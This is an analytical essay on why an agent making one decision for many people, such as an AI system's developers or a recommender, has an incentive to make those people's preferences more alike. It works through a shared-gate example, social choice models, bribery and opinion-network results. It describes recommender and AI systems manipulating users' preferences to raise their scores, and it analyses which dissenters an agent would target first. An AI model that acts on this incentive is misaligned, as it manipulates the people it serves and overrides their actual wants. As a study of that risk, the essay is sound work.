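# The incentive to homogenize people's preferences when one agent serves them all

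## One decision for people who want different things

An agent that acts for many people often has to choose one thing for all of them. A city council sets one speed limit for a street, a central bank sets one interest rate, and a company that trains an AI system chooses one set of default behaviors for all users. The people affected rarely agree, so any choice will suit some of them better than others. Homogenizing preferences means changing what people want so that their preferences are more alike. An agent tasked with satisfying a group may have an incentive to do this, because a single decision can suit the group better when its members want the same thing. The argument that this incentive exists draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, and on the theory of sequential decisions, in which each choice affects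 the situation the agent faces next.

### Five residents and a closing hour

Five residents live around a shared square with a gate. An agent, either a caretaker or a piece of software, decides when the gate closes each night. Four residents want it to close at 22:00, and the fifth wants 02:00.

Each resident is a constituent, one of the people whose preferences the agent is meant to serve. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, use "stakeholder" for much the same role, and include people such as small children, who may need somebody else to speak for them. The closing hour is a joint decision, a single choice that binds all constituents, because the gate cannot be open for one resident and shut for the other four. If each resident had a private garden, the agent could give everyone the hour they liked.

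The preference profile lists what each constituent prefers at a given moment. Here it is 22:00, 22:00, 22:00, 22:00, 02:00. A profile can also record more than each person's favorite. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, record each person's ranking of all the alternatives. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, record a number for each person and each alternative. A ranking shows that the fifth resident likes 01:00 better than midnight but not by how much, so nobody can add her satisfaction to her neighbors'.

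Suppose a resident gets 10 points when the gate closes at her preferred hour and loses one point for each hour it closes earlier or later. These figures are stipulated, and comparing residents' points assumes that a point means the same amount of satisfaction for everyone. Kulkarni and Neth need that assumption too. In their version, each person's scale may start from a different zero, but everyone's scale must use the same unit.

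Aggregate satisfaction is one score that combines how well a decision fits each constituent's preferences. By default it is the sum, which Kulkarni and Neth also use. Boutilier and Procaccia (2012), in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, instead count the people whose first choice the agent has selected. Another approach, maximin, considers only how satisfied the worst-off person is. Kulkarni and Neth mention it as one that takes account of equity.

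| Closing hour | Sum of satisfactions | Residents who get their first choice | Satisfaction of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 46 | 4 | 6 |
| 23:00 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| 00:00 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| 01:00 | 37 | 0 | 7 |
| 02:00 | 34 | 1 | 6 |

An agent that maximizes the sum or follows the majority closes the gate at 22:00. One that does the best it can for the worst-off resident closes it at midnight, which no resident asked for. The choice of measure also determines who is a dissenter, meaning a constituent whose preference differs from the decision the agent would otherwise take. Only the resident who wants 02:00 is a dissenter under the sum, but all five residents are dissenters under the worst-off measure.

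### Preferences that respond to decisions

Social choice theory generally takes the profile as given and, as Kulkarni and Neth point out, assumes that preferences stay fixed whatever the planner has decided before. In practice, a decision can change what residents want. After a year of early closing, the fifth resident may have found another place to spend her evenings and stopped caring about the gate, or she may want 02:00 more strongly than before. Preferences are endogenous when the agent serving them changes them in this way, through its decisions or messages.

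Parkes and Procaccia built a model for such cases, with the American online advocacy group MoveOn as their running example. MoveOn had more than five million members and a handful of staff. The staff pick a cause and campaign on it, members' preferences usually change as a result, and the next choice of cause starts from the changed preferences. For each member, the model specifies how likely she is to hold each possible ranking in the next period, given her present ranking and the alternative just chosen. In the example of the square, if the gate closes at 22:00 this month, the fifth resident might have a one-in-ten chance of wanting 22:00 next month and otherwise still want 02:00. The model allows preferences to change in any direction, so it can also describe a person who wants a thing more because she cannot have it. Parkes and Procaccia treat the probabilities as given, but Boutilier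 and Procaccia warn that they may be difficult or even impossible to obtain in practice.

When decisions have later effects, the agent needs a way to weigh this month against later months. It usually multiplies future satisfaction by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for each month of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a point next month counts as 0.9 of a point now, and a point the month after counts as 0.81. Suppose that repairing the lamps would lower the residents' total satisfaction by 3 points this month and raise it by 1 point in every month afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later points are worth 9 today, so the agent orders the repairs. At 0.5, they are worth only 1, so it doesn't. A patient agent, meaning one with a factor close to 1, gives a lot of weight to the residents' future satisfaction and therefore to their future preferences.

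### Moving the decision and moving the people

Satisfaction depends on how well a decision fits a preference, so an agent can increase it by changing either one. Suppose the gate now closes at midnight, which gives a sum of 40. Closing it at 22:00 raises the sum to 46, the highest any hour can give with the residents' current preferences. The fifth resident accounts for all 4 points still missing from the maximum of 50. If the agent can vary only the closing hour, those points can come only from a change in what she wants. With the gate still closing at 22:00, the sum would be 48 if she came to prefer midnight and 50 if she came to prefer 22:00. This example doesn't show whether an agent would try to change her preference, or whether the extra points would be worth having.

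A change in preferences homogenizes them only if it brings them closer together overall. The average gap between two residents' preferred hours, taken over all ten pairs, is 1.6 hours. If the fifth resident comes to want midnight, the gap falls to 0.8, so preferences have become more homogeneous even though she still disagrees with her neighbors. If all five come to want an hour later, the gap stays at 1.6 and the change isn't homogenizing. The change also doesn't have to be toward the majority's preference, since persuading the four to want 02:00 would reduce the gap to zero, and so would persuading the fifth to want 22:00.

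### What homogenizing is not

People can come to ask for the same hour, or live with it without complaint, for reasons mostly unrelated to a change in what they want.

Correcting a false belief can change the hour a resident asks for without changing what she cares about. Suppose the fifth resident wants 02:00 only because she waits in the square for a night bus that she thinks leaves at 01:50. A neighbor tells her that the timetable has changed and the last bus now leaves at 21:50, so she asks for 22:00 instead. She still cares about having a place to wait for the bus, and she would want 02:00 again if the old timetable came back. To homogenize her preference, the agent would have to make her care less about the late evening without changing what she knows about buses. Correcting a belief can also make people disagree more. One of the four may want 22:00 only because he believes that a bylaw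 forbids anything later, and learning that it doesn't would set him apart from the others.

Formal models tend not to distinguish beliefs from wants. Boutilier and Procaccia describe the changes in their model as people revising their beliefs about how good the alternatives are, but the model records only that one ranking has replaced another, which could also happen through a change of taste. The line between informing and homogenizing can also blur. An agent might correct only those mistakes whose correction brings residents closer to 22:00. Everything it told them would be true, but selecting corrections for that effect is much closer to homogenizing than to informing.

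Approval that people report but do not feel is easier to define and harder to detect. At a residents' meeting the agent asks for a show of hands for 22:00, and the fifth resident, outnumbered and tired of the argument, raises hers. A score computed from raised hands is now 50, but her satisfaction with the early closing is still 6, so the true sum is still 46. In a secret ballot she would vote for 02:00 again. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same doubt about whether the judgments people express in the feedback that companies collect to train AI systems match their actual preferences. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the general difficulty an "inversion problem" because behavior need not reveal what a person wants and may instead come from habit, fatigue or strategy. Its example is a smart pantry that infers a preference for Doritos in someone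 who would rather eat better but gives in when they are on the shelf. An agent that sees only votes, clicks and complaints cannot tell whether people have changed what they want or are hiding it, so a drop in complaints about the gate is weak evidence that the residents have come to agree.

Treating people uniformly also differs from making their preferences uniform. The gate closes at 22:00 for everyone, and the fifth resident still wants 02:00. Every joint decision gives people the same outcome, so the shared outcome is no evidence that they want the same thing. This distinction is easy to miss with AI systems, where "homogenization" often refers to outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and they then train the model to produce answers that score well. Halpern,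 Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this compresses conflicting judgments into a single score for use everywhere, and that it treats disagreement among the raters as noise around a shared truth. This makes the answers more alike, but the raters' own opinions can remain unchanged.

A joint decision also doesn't have to be the same every time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, and they point to voting rules that assign each option a probability. The agent could leave the gate open until 02:00 on one night in five, chosen at random. The average sum would fall from 46 to 43.6, but the fifth resident would get her hour some of the time, and nobody's wishes would have to change.

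A compromise likewise adjusts the decision without changing what people want. If the square closes at midnight, each resident still wants a closing time two hours earlier or later. A cleverer agent might ask why they want those times. If the four care about noise and the fifth only likes to sit outdoors, the agent can ban music after 22:00 and keep the gate open until 02:00, and all five may be fully content. Their preferences would still differ, even though the result looks much like agreement, so the old quarrel would return if the music ban lapsed.

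Compromise itself favors sameness. Halpern and colleagues report that, under idealized conditions, the standard way of fitting the score in AI training ranks answers as a Borda count would, placing an answer higher the more likely a randomly chosen rater is to prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. This rule favors answers that no group of raters strongly objects to over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness. Their complaint is reasonable, but it is about how answers are chosen and would apply even if raters' preferences never changed.

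### From five people to a billion

More than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT every week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Much of what such a system does is not a joint decision, since each user gets separate replies that the system can fit to the person. But its developers choose the training and default behavior once for very many people. In that choice, the users are like the residents around the square, except that most of them never take part in any vote. The chatbot also has a kind of access to people's minds that the caretaker who sets the closing hour lacks, because it talks with the people it serves, often about the matters on which they disagree. The system that has to suit them all is therefore also in a position to change what they want.

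## Why agreement raises the satisfaction an agent can reach

With the gate closing at 22:00, the five residents' satisfactions add up to 46. They would add up to 50 if the fifth resident also came to want 22:00. Five premises turn this possibility into an incentive for the agent:

1. The agent's score depends on the preferences people hold after it has acted.
2. One decision binds everyone.
3. Disagreement caps the score: while people want different things, no decision can raise it as high as it could go if they agreed.
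4. The agent's acts can change what people want.
5. The gain in score exceeds the persuasion cost, meaning what the agent gives up in effort, time or lost satisfaction to change someone's preference.

If all five hold, an agent that chooses whatever scores best will score higher by making the residents more alike than by leaving their preferences alone. This is true even if the agent doesn't dislike the fifth resident or care about conformity.

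### Removing one premise at a time

Suppose the residents' association scores the agent by the hours people wanted at the start of the year. After the agent changes the fifth resident's mind, a 22:00 closing still earns only 6 points for her, so the total stays at 46 and the agent gains nothing from persuading her. The usual measures for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites, don't take earlier preferences into account in this way. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

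Without a joint decision, as with the private gardens, the agent could score 50 and nobody would have to agree with anybody.

Some scores also don't reflect how much raters disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI training efforts reduce raters' judgments of two answers to a majority vote before fitting a score to them. The result is the same whether the vote was four to one or five to zero, so an agent would gain nothing by winning over the fifth rater.

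An agent also has no reason to try to change a preference that it cannot affect. If the fifth resident works a late shift and crosses the square on her way home at 02:00, a message from the caretaker is unlikely to change the hour she wants. Many preferences are easier to change. In slides on how recommender systems influence people, Franklin (2022) cites an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the preferences participants had just recorded. Participants often changed their views to match the false record, though some may only have been saving face by reporting a new preference they did not hold.

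Whether persuasion is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the agent values future points. Suppose that winning over the fifth resident takes effort equivalent to 10 points this month and adds 4 points in every month afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later points are worth 36 today, so the agent goes ahead. At 0.5, they are worth only 4, so it doesn't. This assumes that the score counts the agent's effort. If it doesn't, or if software can send the messages with almost no effort, even a very small gain is enough to justify persuasion.

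### The loss that remains after the best decision

If each person is fully satisfied only by her own favorite, one decision can't fully satisfy two people with different favorites, so the total score must fall short of the maximum. Full agreement would therefore raise the score, but finding out by how much, or whether partial agreement would help, requires a specific measure of dissatisfaction.

Suppose a resident's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance, in hours, between the closing time and her ideal. A one-hour miss gives a dissatisfaction of 1, a two-hour miss 4 and a four-hour miss 16, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. This measure is common in planning problems. *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location and the Mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (2011), for example, applies it to choosing a site for a shared facility.

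Let x₁ to xₙ be the ideal hours of n residents, m their mean and d the hour the agent chooses. Each resident's distance from the decision has two parts:

xᵢ − d = (xᵢ − m) + (m − d)

Squaring both sides and adding over all residents gives

Σ(xᵢ − d)² = Σ(xᵢ − m)² + n(m − d)²

The squaring also produces a cross term, 2(m − d)Σ(xᵢ − m), which is zero because distances above and below the mean cancel out. The agent's choice d therefore appears only in the last term, which falls to its minimum of zero when d equals m, so the best decision is the mean. The remaining loss, Σ(xᵢ − m)², equals the number of people times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

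The residents' ideal closing times, in hours after 22:00, are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their mean is 0.8, so the closing time with the lowest total loss is 22:48. Each of the four early residents then has a loss of 0.64 and the fifth has a loss of 10.24, for a total of 12.8. If the fifth resident comes to want midnight, two hours earlier than before, the mean falls to 0.4 and the total loss to 3.2. Of the 9.6 points gained, 8.8 would come from her change of mind even if the gate still closed at 22:48. Only 0.8 comes from moving the closing time to 22:24.

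The remaining loss can also be calculated without the mean, as the sum of the squared gaps between each pair of residents, divided by the number of residents. Here four pairs are 4 hours apart and the rest agree, so the loss is again 4 × 16 ÷ 5 = 12.8. The loss depends only on the differences between people, so it would not change if all five came to want closing to be an hour later. An agent that can choose any closing time therefore gains from a change in the residents' preferences only when the change lowers their variance, and so homogenizes them.

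That conclusion fails when the agent's options are limited. Suppose a bylaw requires the gate to close by 21:00. Even if all five residents wanted 22:00, the gate would still close an hour too early for them, and the agent could raise their satisfaction by shifting their preferences toward 21:00. It would then have a reason to make their preferences easier to satisfy as well as more alike.

The agent's gain from changing the fifth resident's preference depends on how it measures satisfaction. If each hour of distance subtracts one point, the best closing time is 22:00, the median of the five ideals, and each hour she moves toward it adds one point. With squared distances, her first hour of movement adds 5.6 points, and the next three add 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8. If each hour of persuasion subtracted 3 points, the agent would bring her only as far as midnight, so the incentive does not always lead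 to full agreement. If the agent counts only the residents who get their first choice, it gains nothing until she moves all the way, which adds one satisfied resident.

### Russell's argument about a single user

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion with only one person involved. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the algorithms that select content on social media. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximize the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better to change the user's preferences than just to learn them, because it can make them more predictable and then supply items that the user is very likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he says the consequences include a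 resurgence of fascism.

Russell's reasoning explains why a capable algorithm would have this incentive, but it is reasonable to doubt that the algorithms of the time acted on it as much as he suggests. A fairly simple algorithm may gain much more by learning a user's existing preferences than by slowly changing those preferences. A user who clicks on ten videos in a row from a new channel may have discovered something that suits an existing taste.

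Carroll and colleagues designed a simulation so that a recommender trained to maximize engagement over many steps would act on this incentive. The simulated users started with similar tastes. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving people there. The long-run recommender drove the cohort to one spot and earned a total engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for one trained to maximize engagement only at the next step. Judged by the users' initial tastes, however, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the next-step recommender 1.99. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

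In Russell's argument, the incentive arises because the agent doesn't know exactly what the user wants or can't fully supply it. The user clicks somewhat at random, or the site has more content for some tastes than for others. If an agent knew exactly what a single resident wanted and could provide it, she would get all 10 of her points and the agent would gain nothing by changing her. When one decision has to serve several people who want different things, some points are lost even if the agent knows every ideal exactly and can choose any hour. The fifth resident would get her 02:00 if she lived on the square alone, so her wish lowers the score only because her neighbors want something else.

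Making one decision for many people also changes the direction in which an agent pushes their preferences. A site with personal feeds could gain by driving some users to one political extreme and others to the opposite one, since both groups would become easier to predict. When everyone shares one decision, such a split greatly increases the agent's loss. If the agent in the square pushed three residents to want 20:00 and the other two to want 04:00, the smallest possible loss would rise from 12.8 to 76.8. Division may still help rulers whose aim is to stay in power rather than to find a decision that suits everyone.

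An incentive that applies to each user separately can still make a whole population more alike if the same tastes are easiest to serve in everyone. This happened to the simulated cohort, even though each user received separate recommendations. Franklin describes a related process in which recommenders show people a narrow selection of popular content. This makes people more alike and more predictable, which benefits the system's owners, though he says the effect is often unintended. In these cases sameness is a by-product, and the agent would do equally well with users who were predictable in different ways.

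Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists two open problems: how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, and how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell treats these problems as separate, but they become connected when a machine makes one decision for several people, because making people agree is a way of making their preferences easier to satisfy.

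### Serving people separately

If the agent can give people different things, it doesn't need them to want the same thing. A music service, for example, can play jazz to one listener and folk to another at the same time. The incentive to homogenize preferences applies only to outcomes that people still share, so the argument becomes weaker as more decisions become personal.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the goal of aligning a single powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. They prefer many systems, each following standards suited to its role. A tutoring system and a legal assistant could then serve different ends, and neither would have to maximize everyone's total satisfaction.

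Some joint decisions would still remain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards for each system, and a standard that covers all users of a legal assistant is one decision for many people. But people can often accept a common standard without sharing each other's goals, as drivers with different destinations accept the same traffic rules. There would probably be less to gain from homogenizing preferences than if one system had to settle everything.

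Separate service also takes some effort from users, who have to tell the agent what they want. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models users who weigh that effort against the chance of getting a result that fits them better. Those with the most common tastes say nothing and accept the AI's default output. Users with more unusual tastes share more information, and those whose tastes are unusual enough stop using the AI. Because many users settle for something closer to the default than they would like, the outputs vary less than their preferences do.

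Nobody's preferences change in this model, but it implies that an agent can face a weak form of the joint-decision problem even when it can treat everyone differently. The default works like a closing hour that residents can have changed by filling in a form. For those who don't fill it in, the agent's score depends on how close their tastes are to the default. The agent could raise its score by choosing a better default, shortening the form or drawing people's tastes toward the default. It gains less from changing people's preferences when those preferences are easier to state.

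### When agreement makes people harder to satisfy

Agreement lowers the satisfaction an agent can reach when goods are rival, meaning that one person can have them only if another goes without. Suppose four people move into a house with four bedrooms. If each has a different favorite, all of them can have their first choice. If they rank the rooms identically, one person gets their first choice, one their second, one their third and one their fourth. The average rank is 2.5 however the agent assigns the rooms, so the agent would have an incentive to make the four people's tastes differ.

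The difference grows with the size of the group. *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022) studies equal numbers of students and schools, with one seat per school and students who rank the schools independently and at random. If the assignment minimizes the average rank, students on average get better than their second choice, however many students there are. In simulations with 100 students, the average rank was 1.8 and the worst-placed student got their sixth choice. If all 100 students ranked the schools identically, the average rank would be 50.5 and one student would get the school that everyone ranked last.

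Most real tastes lie between these extremes, and models differ more on the size of the effect than on its direction. *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences* (Wang, 2026) studies markets in which each side ranks the other, as when men and women choose partners. A single number sets how closely individual rankings follow a common order. When rankings are random, the side that proposes gets partners whose average rank grows only as the logarithm of the number of people, n. With any fixed correlation, however weak, the average in a large market with sides of equal size is close to (n + 1)/2, about the middle of the list.

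Wang proves this for stable matchings, in which no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other, but the reason for the poor average doesn't depend on stability. In a large market, nobody's ranking of anyone differs from the common order by more than a small multiple of the logarithm of n, so however people are matched, those who get partners low in that order will be disappointed. The result holds in the limit of very large markets, and the weaker the correlation, the larger the market must be for the effect to appear.

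Shared preferences seem to have done less harm in Budapest school admissions. Ortega and Klein used data on 244 schools and 10,131 students, whose preferences were highly correlated. When they estimated each student's full ranking of the schools, the best assignment gave students their 2.7th choice on average. They expect a figure near 1 when schools have many seats and students have independent tastes. Overlapping tastes therefore seem to have left these students somewhat worse off, but the average student still got a school very near the top of a list of 244. Each school had many places, so a shared favorite was much less of a problem than in a house with one south-facing room.

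Differences in taste can also leave everyone with more than a fair share when money changes hands. MacTutor's *Knaster*, a page on the Polish mathematician's method for dividing an inheritance, gives an example with three heirs and one car. Ann values the car at £9,000, and the figures imply that Bob values it at £8,100 and Carol at £7,200. Ann takes the car and pays Bob £3,000 and Carol £2,700. Each ends up £300 better off than with a third of what he or she thinks the car is worth. The total gain of £900 is the difference between Ann's valuation and the average of the three, so there would have been no gain if all three had valued the car equally.

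Disagreement thus limits an agent's score when people must share an outcome, but can raise it when they divide things up. Many agents handle both kinds of task. If a town council persuaded everyone to love the lakeside, it could easily decide where to build a park, but it would then have a long queue for lakeside flats. Whether such an agent gains from homogenizing preferences depends on which task contributes more to its score. It might do best to make tastes more alike in one matter and more varied in another.

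### Other ways to recover the missing points

Even when one decision binds everyone, the agent may be able to raise the score without changing anyone's preferences, for example by finding a new option. If the four early residents object only to noise, the ban on music after 22:00 lets the gate stay open until 02:00. The loss calculated from the variance applies only when the agent can change nothing except the closing hour.

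Another option is to split the group. If the fifth resident had access to a second square with its own gate, the agent could close one gate at 22:00 and the other at 02:00. When loss is measured by squared distance, splitting people into two groups reduces it by the product of the group sizes, divided by the total number of people and multiplied by the square of the gap between the groups' means. Here the reduction is 4 × 1 ÷ 5 × 16 = 12.8, which is the entire loss. Some loss remains when preferences are more evenly spread. If the residents wanted 22:00, 23:00, midnight, 01:00 and 02:00, the loss would be 10, and separating the two earliest from the other three would reduce it to 2.5. The agent would still gain from agreement within each group, but much less than before. Some groups can't practically be split. A central bank, for example, can't easily run two interest rates for one currency.

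Compensation, by contrast, moves points between people without raising their sum. Suppose the gate now closes at midnight, which gives each resident 8 points, and residents can pay one another in something worth the same to all of them. Moving the closing time to 22:00 raises the four early residents to 10 and lowers the fifth to 6. If each of the four gives the fifth half a point, they have 9.5 each and she is back at 8. Nobody has lost by the change, which may matter a great deal for fairness and for getting the fifth resident's consent. But the sum is 46 with or without the payments, so the gap between 46 and 50 remains.

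| What the agent does | Sum of satisfactions | Whose preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the gate at 22:00 | 46 | Nobody's |
| Closes it at 22:00 and has the four compensate the fifth | 46 | Nobody's |
| Gives the fifth resident a second square that closes at 02:00 | 50 | Nobody's |
| Bans music after 22:00 and closes at 02:00 | 50, if the four objected only to noise | Nobody's |
| Persuades the fifth resident to want 22:00 | 50 | The fifth resident's |

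Persuasion gains the agent no more than a second square or a successful music ban would, so the agent has to compare the costs of all three. It is therefore not enough to assume that the gain from persuasion exceeds its cost. If the agent expects to gain 36 points from either persuading the fifth resident or banning music, but persuasion costs 10 points and enforcing the ban costs 3, it will ban the music. It then has nothing left to gain from changing her mind. For the argument to hold, homogenizing must be worth more, after costs, than every other remedy the agent could use.

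The easiest remedy varies from case to case. A second square needs land, and a new option needs somebody to think of it. An agent that already talks with all its constituents can try persuasion with little extra effort, and the effort needed to reach each person also affects whom it would try to persuade first. But a second gate keeps working when new residents arrive with their own ideas about the evening, whereas the agent would have to persuade each newcomer. Persuasion is more useful when the same disagreement affects many decisions, because someone who has stopped caring about late evenings no longer stands in the way of an agreement about the street lamps or the last bus. A more capable agent would be better at both inventing options and persuading people, so greater ability alone does not determine which it would choose.

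## Which constituents an agent would move first

An agent that has decided to persuade people still has to choose whom to persuade. The choice looks easy when the square has only one dissenter, so suppose that one of the four early residents moves out and is replaced by someone who wants 23:00. Three residents now want 22:00, one wants 23:00 and one wants 02:00. The agent could try to persuade the newcomer, the resident who wants 02:00, or one of the three who want 22:00. Its best choice depends on how it combines the residents' satisfactions into a score.

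### How the score picks the target

The table shows how many points the agent gains when one resident's ideal moves by an hour and the agent then resets the gate to the best hour.

| What the agent scores | Best hour at the start | The 02:00 resident moves to 01:00 | The newcomer moves to 22:00 | One 22:00 resident moves to 23:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, summed | 23:00 | 5.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
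| Plain distances, summed | 22:00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Residents who get their first choice | 22:00 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Satisfaction of the worst-off | 00:00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With squared distances, the people furthest from the decision offer the most. Take a resident whose ideal lies d hours from the mean, and let her move δ hours toward it. If the gate stayed where it was, her loss would fall from d² to (d − δ)², a gain of 2dδ − δ². Her move also shifts the mean by δ/n, and resetting the gate to the new mean recovers another δ²/n. The total gain is

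2dδ − (1 − 1/n)δ²

For a very small move the squared terms hardly matter, so each hour of movement is worth about twice the resident's distance from the decision. The resident who wants 02:00 is three hours from the mean and those who want 22:00 are one hour from it, so her first few minutes of movement gain three times as much as the same movement by one of them. The newcomer is already at the mean, and moving her to 22:00 would make matters slightly worse because it would leave the 02:00 resident further from everyone else.

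If residents differ in how hard they are to persuade, the agent should divide each person's distance by the effort needed to shift their preference by an hour, and start with whoever has the highest result. It would start with the 02:00 resident unless shifting her by an hour took more than three times as much effort as shifting an early resident. The gain from persuading her shrinks as she comes closer, so the agent might later work on others too. If everyone were equally hard to persuade, it would work on her alone until she wanted 23:00, like the newcomer, and then on both of them together.

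When the score uses plain distances, a person's distance from the median doesn't affect how much the agent gains by moving their preference. The agent gains one point for each hour it moves either the newcomer or the resident who wants 02:00 toward the median of 22:00, so it starts with whichever is easier to persuade.

An agent that counts first choices would try to move the newcomer first, who is only an hour short, while the resident who wants 02:00 is four hours short. Any score with a cutoff, such as the number of customers who renew a subscription, works in much the same way. The agent focuses most on people just short of the cutoff and mostly leaves alone those far from it.

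If the score depends only on the worst-off person, the gate closes at midnight, two hours from the ideals at both ends. Only the ideals at those ends affect the score, so persuading the newcomer gains nothing. Moving one of the three who want 22:00 also gains nothing, because the other two still want it. The resident who wants 02:00 is the only one at her end, and every hour she moves toward the others raises the score by half a point. Planners may choose this measure out of concern for whoever fares worst, but when the agent can change people's preferences, it can give the agent a reason to aim all its persuasion at one person whose preference nobody else shares.

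*Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (2025) considers a similar range of aims for someone who sends information to people in a network. The sender may want to bring opinions close to a target, make them more or less alike, or get as many people as possible into a desired range. The paper measures how much opinions differ by the sum of their squared distances from the average, which is also the loss that remains in the square after the best decision.

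### Few or cheap

Being outnumbered and being easy to persuade are separate reasons for an agent to pick someone. In the original example, four residents want 22:00 and one wants 02:00. If the agent loses 1 point for each hour it moves a resident, it loses 4 points by getting everyone to agree on 22:00, because one person moves four hours. It loses 16 by getting them to agree on 02:00, because four people do. Either agreement brings the sum of satisfactions to 50, so the agent moves the dissenter because she is outnumbered, even though she is no easier to persuade than her neighbors.

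Now suppose that she is stubborn, or avoids the agent, so that moving her preference by an hour takes five times as many points. Agreement on 22:00 then takes 20 points and agreement on 02:00 still takes 16, so the agent moves the majority. The threshold is four because there are four early residents for each dissenter, and the agent moves the majority only if the dissenter is more than four times as hard to move as each of them. In a town where 990 people want one thing and 10 want another, each dissenter would have to be more than 99 times as hard to move as each of the others before the agent preferred to move the 990. A small minority therefore escapes being moved only if its members are far harder to persuade than the majority, while a slight difference in difficulty can decide which of two nearly equal camps the agent moves. Being easy to persuade reduces a person's influence on the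 outcome, much as having a smaller vote would.

These figures assume that persuading someone to move a fourth hour takes no more effort than persuading them to move the first. People may well give up a little of what they want more readily than all of it. If the effort for each person is the square of the hours moved, agreement on 22:00 takes 16 units, agreement on 02:00 takes 64, and agreement on 22:48 takes 12.8. The agent then moves everyone, the dissenter by 3.2 hours and her neighbors by 48 minutes each.

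The size of a group also matters less when the agent can address many people at once. If a single notice on the gate would persuade everyone who reads it, persuading four residents takes no more effort than persuading one. An agent that has to persuade people one by one therefore has more reason to target minorities than one that can broadcast.

### Buying votes and shifting opinions

Voting researchers have studied a closely related problem called bribery. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, ask whether an outsider with a fixed budget can make a favored candidate win by paying voters to change their votes. They show that an algorithm can answer this efficiently when each voter has a price and the candidate with the most first choices wins. The algorithm tries every possible final vote count for the favorite. For each count, it buys the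 cheapest supporters of every rival with more votes than that, until no rival exceeds the count. If the favorite is still short of the count, it buys the cheapest remaining voters. It then checks whether any of these plans fits the budget.

The procedure considers whom each voter supports now as well as the price of the vote. Faliszewski and colleagues illustrate why current support matters with voters who carry different weights. One rival has two supporters worth four votes each, another has a single supporter worth five, and the favorite has one worth two. A briber who can afford only one voter should choose one worth four, which gives the favorite six votes and leaves the rivals with four and five. Bribing the voter worth five would give the favorite seven votes, but the first rival would still have eight.

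When voters differ in both price and weight, the problem becomes NP-complete even with two candidates, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This probably gives voters little protection, because the difficulty arises only when both the prices and the weights are very large numbers.

*Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) comes closer to a cost per hour. In its model, the briber pays for each swap of two neighboring candidates in a voter's ranking, so a larger change costs more. If the gate can close on any hour from 22:00 to 02:00, the resident who wants 02:00 ranks 22:00 last, and the agent would have to pay for four swaps to move 22:00 to the top.

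A briber wants a particular option to win and can stop once it does. An agent that maximizes satisfaction doesn't care which hour wins, and it keeps gaining until everyone agrees. If it counts first choices, its task is simpler than the briber's. For each hour, it counts the residents who already want that hour, adds as many others as its resources allow it to win over, starting with the easiest, and then picks the hour with the highest total. A bribed voter may also still want what she wanted before, like the resident who raises her hand at the meeting. Bribery would therefore raise the score of an agent judged by votes, but not of one judged by how people feel about the outcome.

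Bribery models generally treat voters as separate, but people also influence each other. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, use a standard model in which everyone has a fixed innate opinion s and an expressed opinion z that shifts with the company they keep. Each person's expressed opinion is an average of her own innate opinion and what her contacts express, where w is the strength of each connection:

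zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼ)

A planner has a limited budget for lowering people's innate opinions and wants their expressed opinions to end up as close together as possible. The planner measures closeness by adding the squared distances from the average opinion to the squared gaps between people in contact, with each gap weighted by the strength of the connection. Musco and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning the computation time grows manageably with the size of the network.

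Their formulas also imply a version of the rule for squared distances. For a small change in someone's innate opinion, the gain per unit of change is twice the distance between her expressed opinion and the average, so the planner should start with the people who sound most extreme after talking with their friends. Suppose the resident who wants 02:00 is friends with all four neighbors, who don't talk to one another, and every connection has a strength of 1. She will ask for 23:20 and they will ask for 22:40. If a sixth resident with no friends wants midnight, the average request is 23:00. The agent would begin with him, because his request is an hour from the average and hers is only 20 minutes from it, even though her innate opinion is much further from the others'.

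Simulations by Musco and colleagues fit this reasoning. In networks where a few people had most of the connections, the best plan tended to lower the highest innate opinions. In one case with a small budget, however, it changed only the opinions of people other than the one with the highest. Network position mattered less when the budget was larger.

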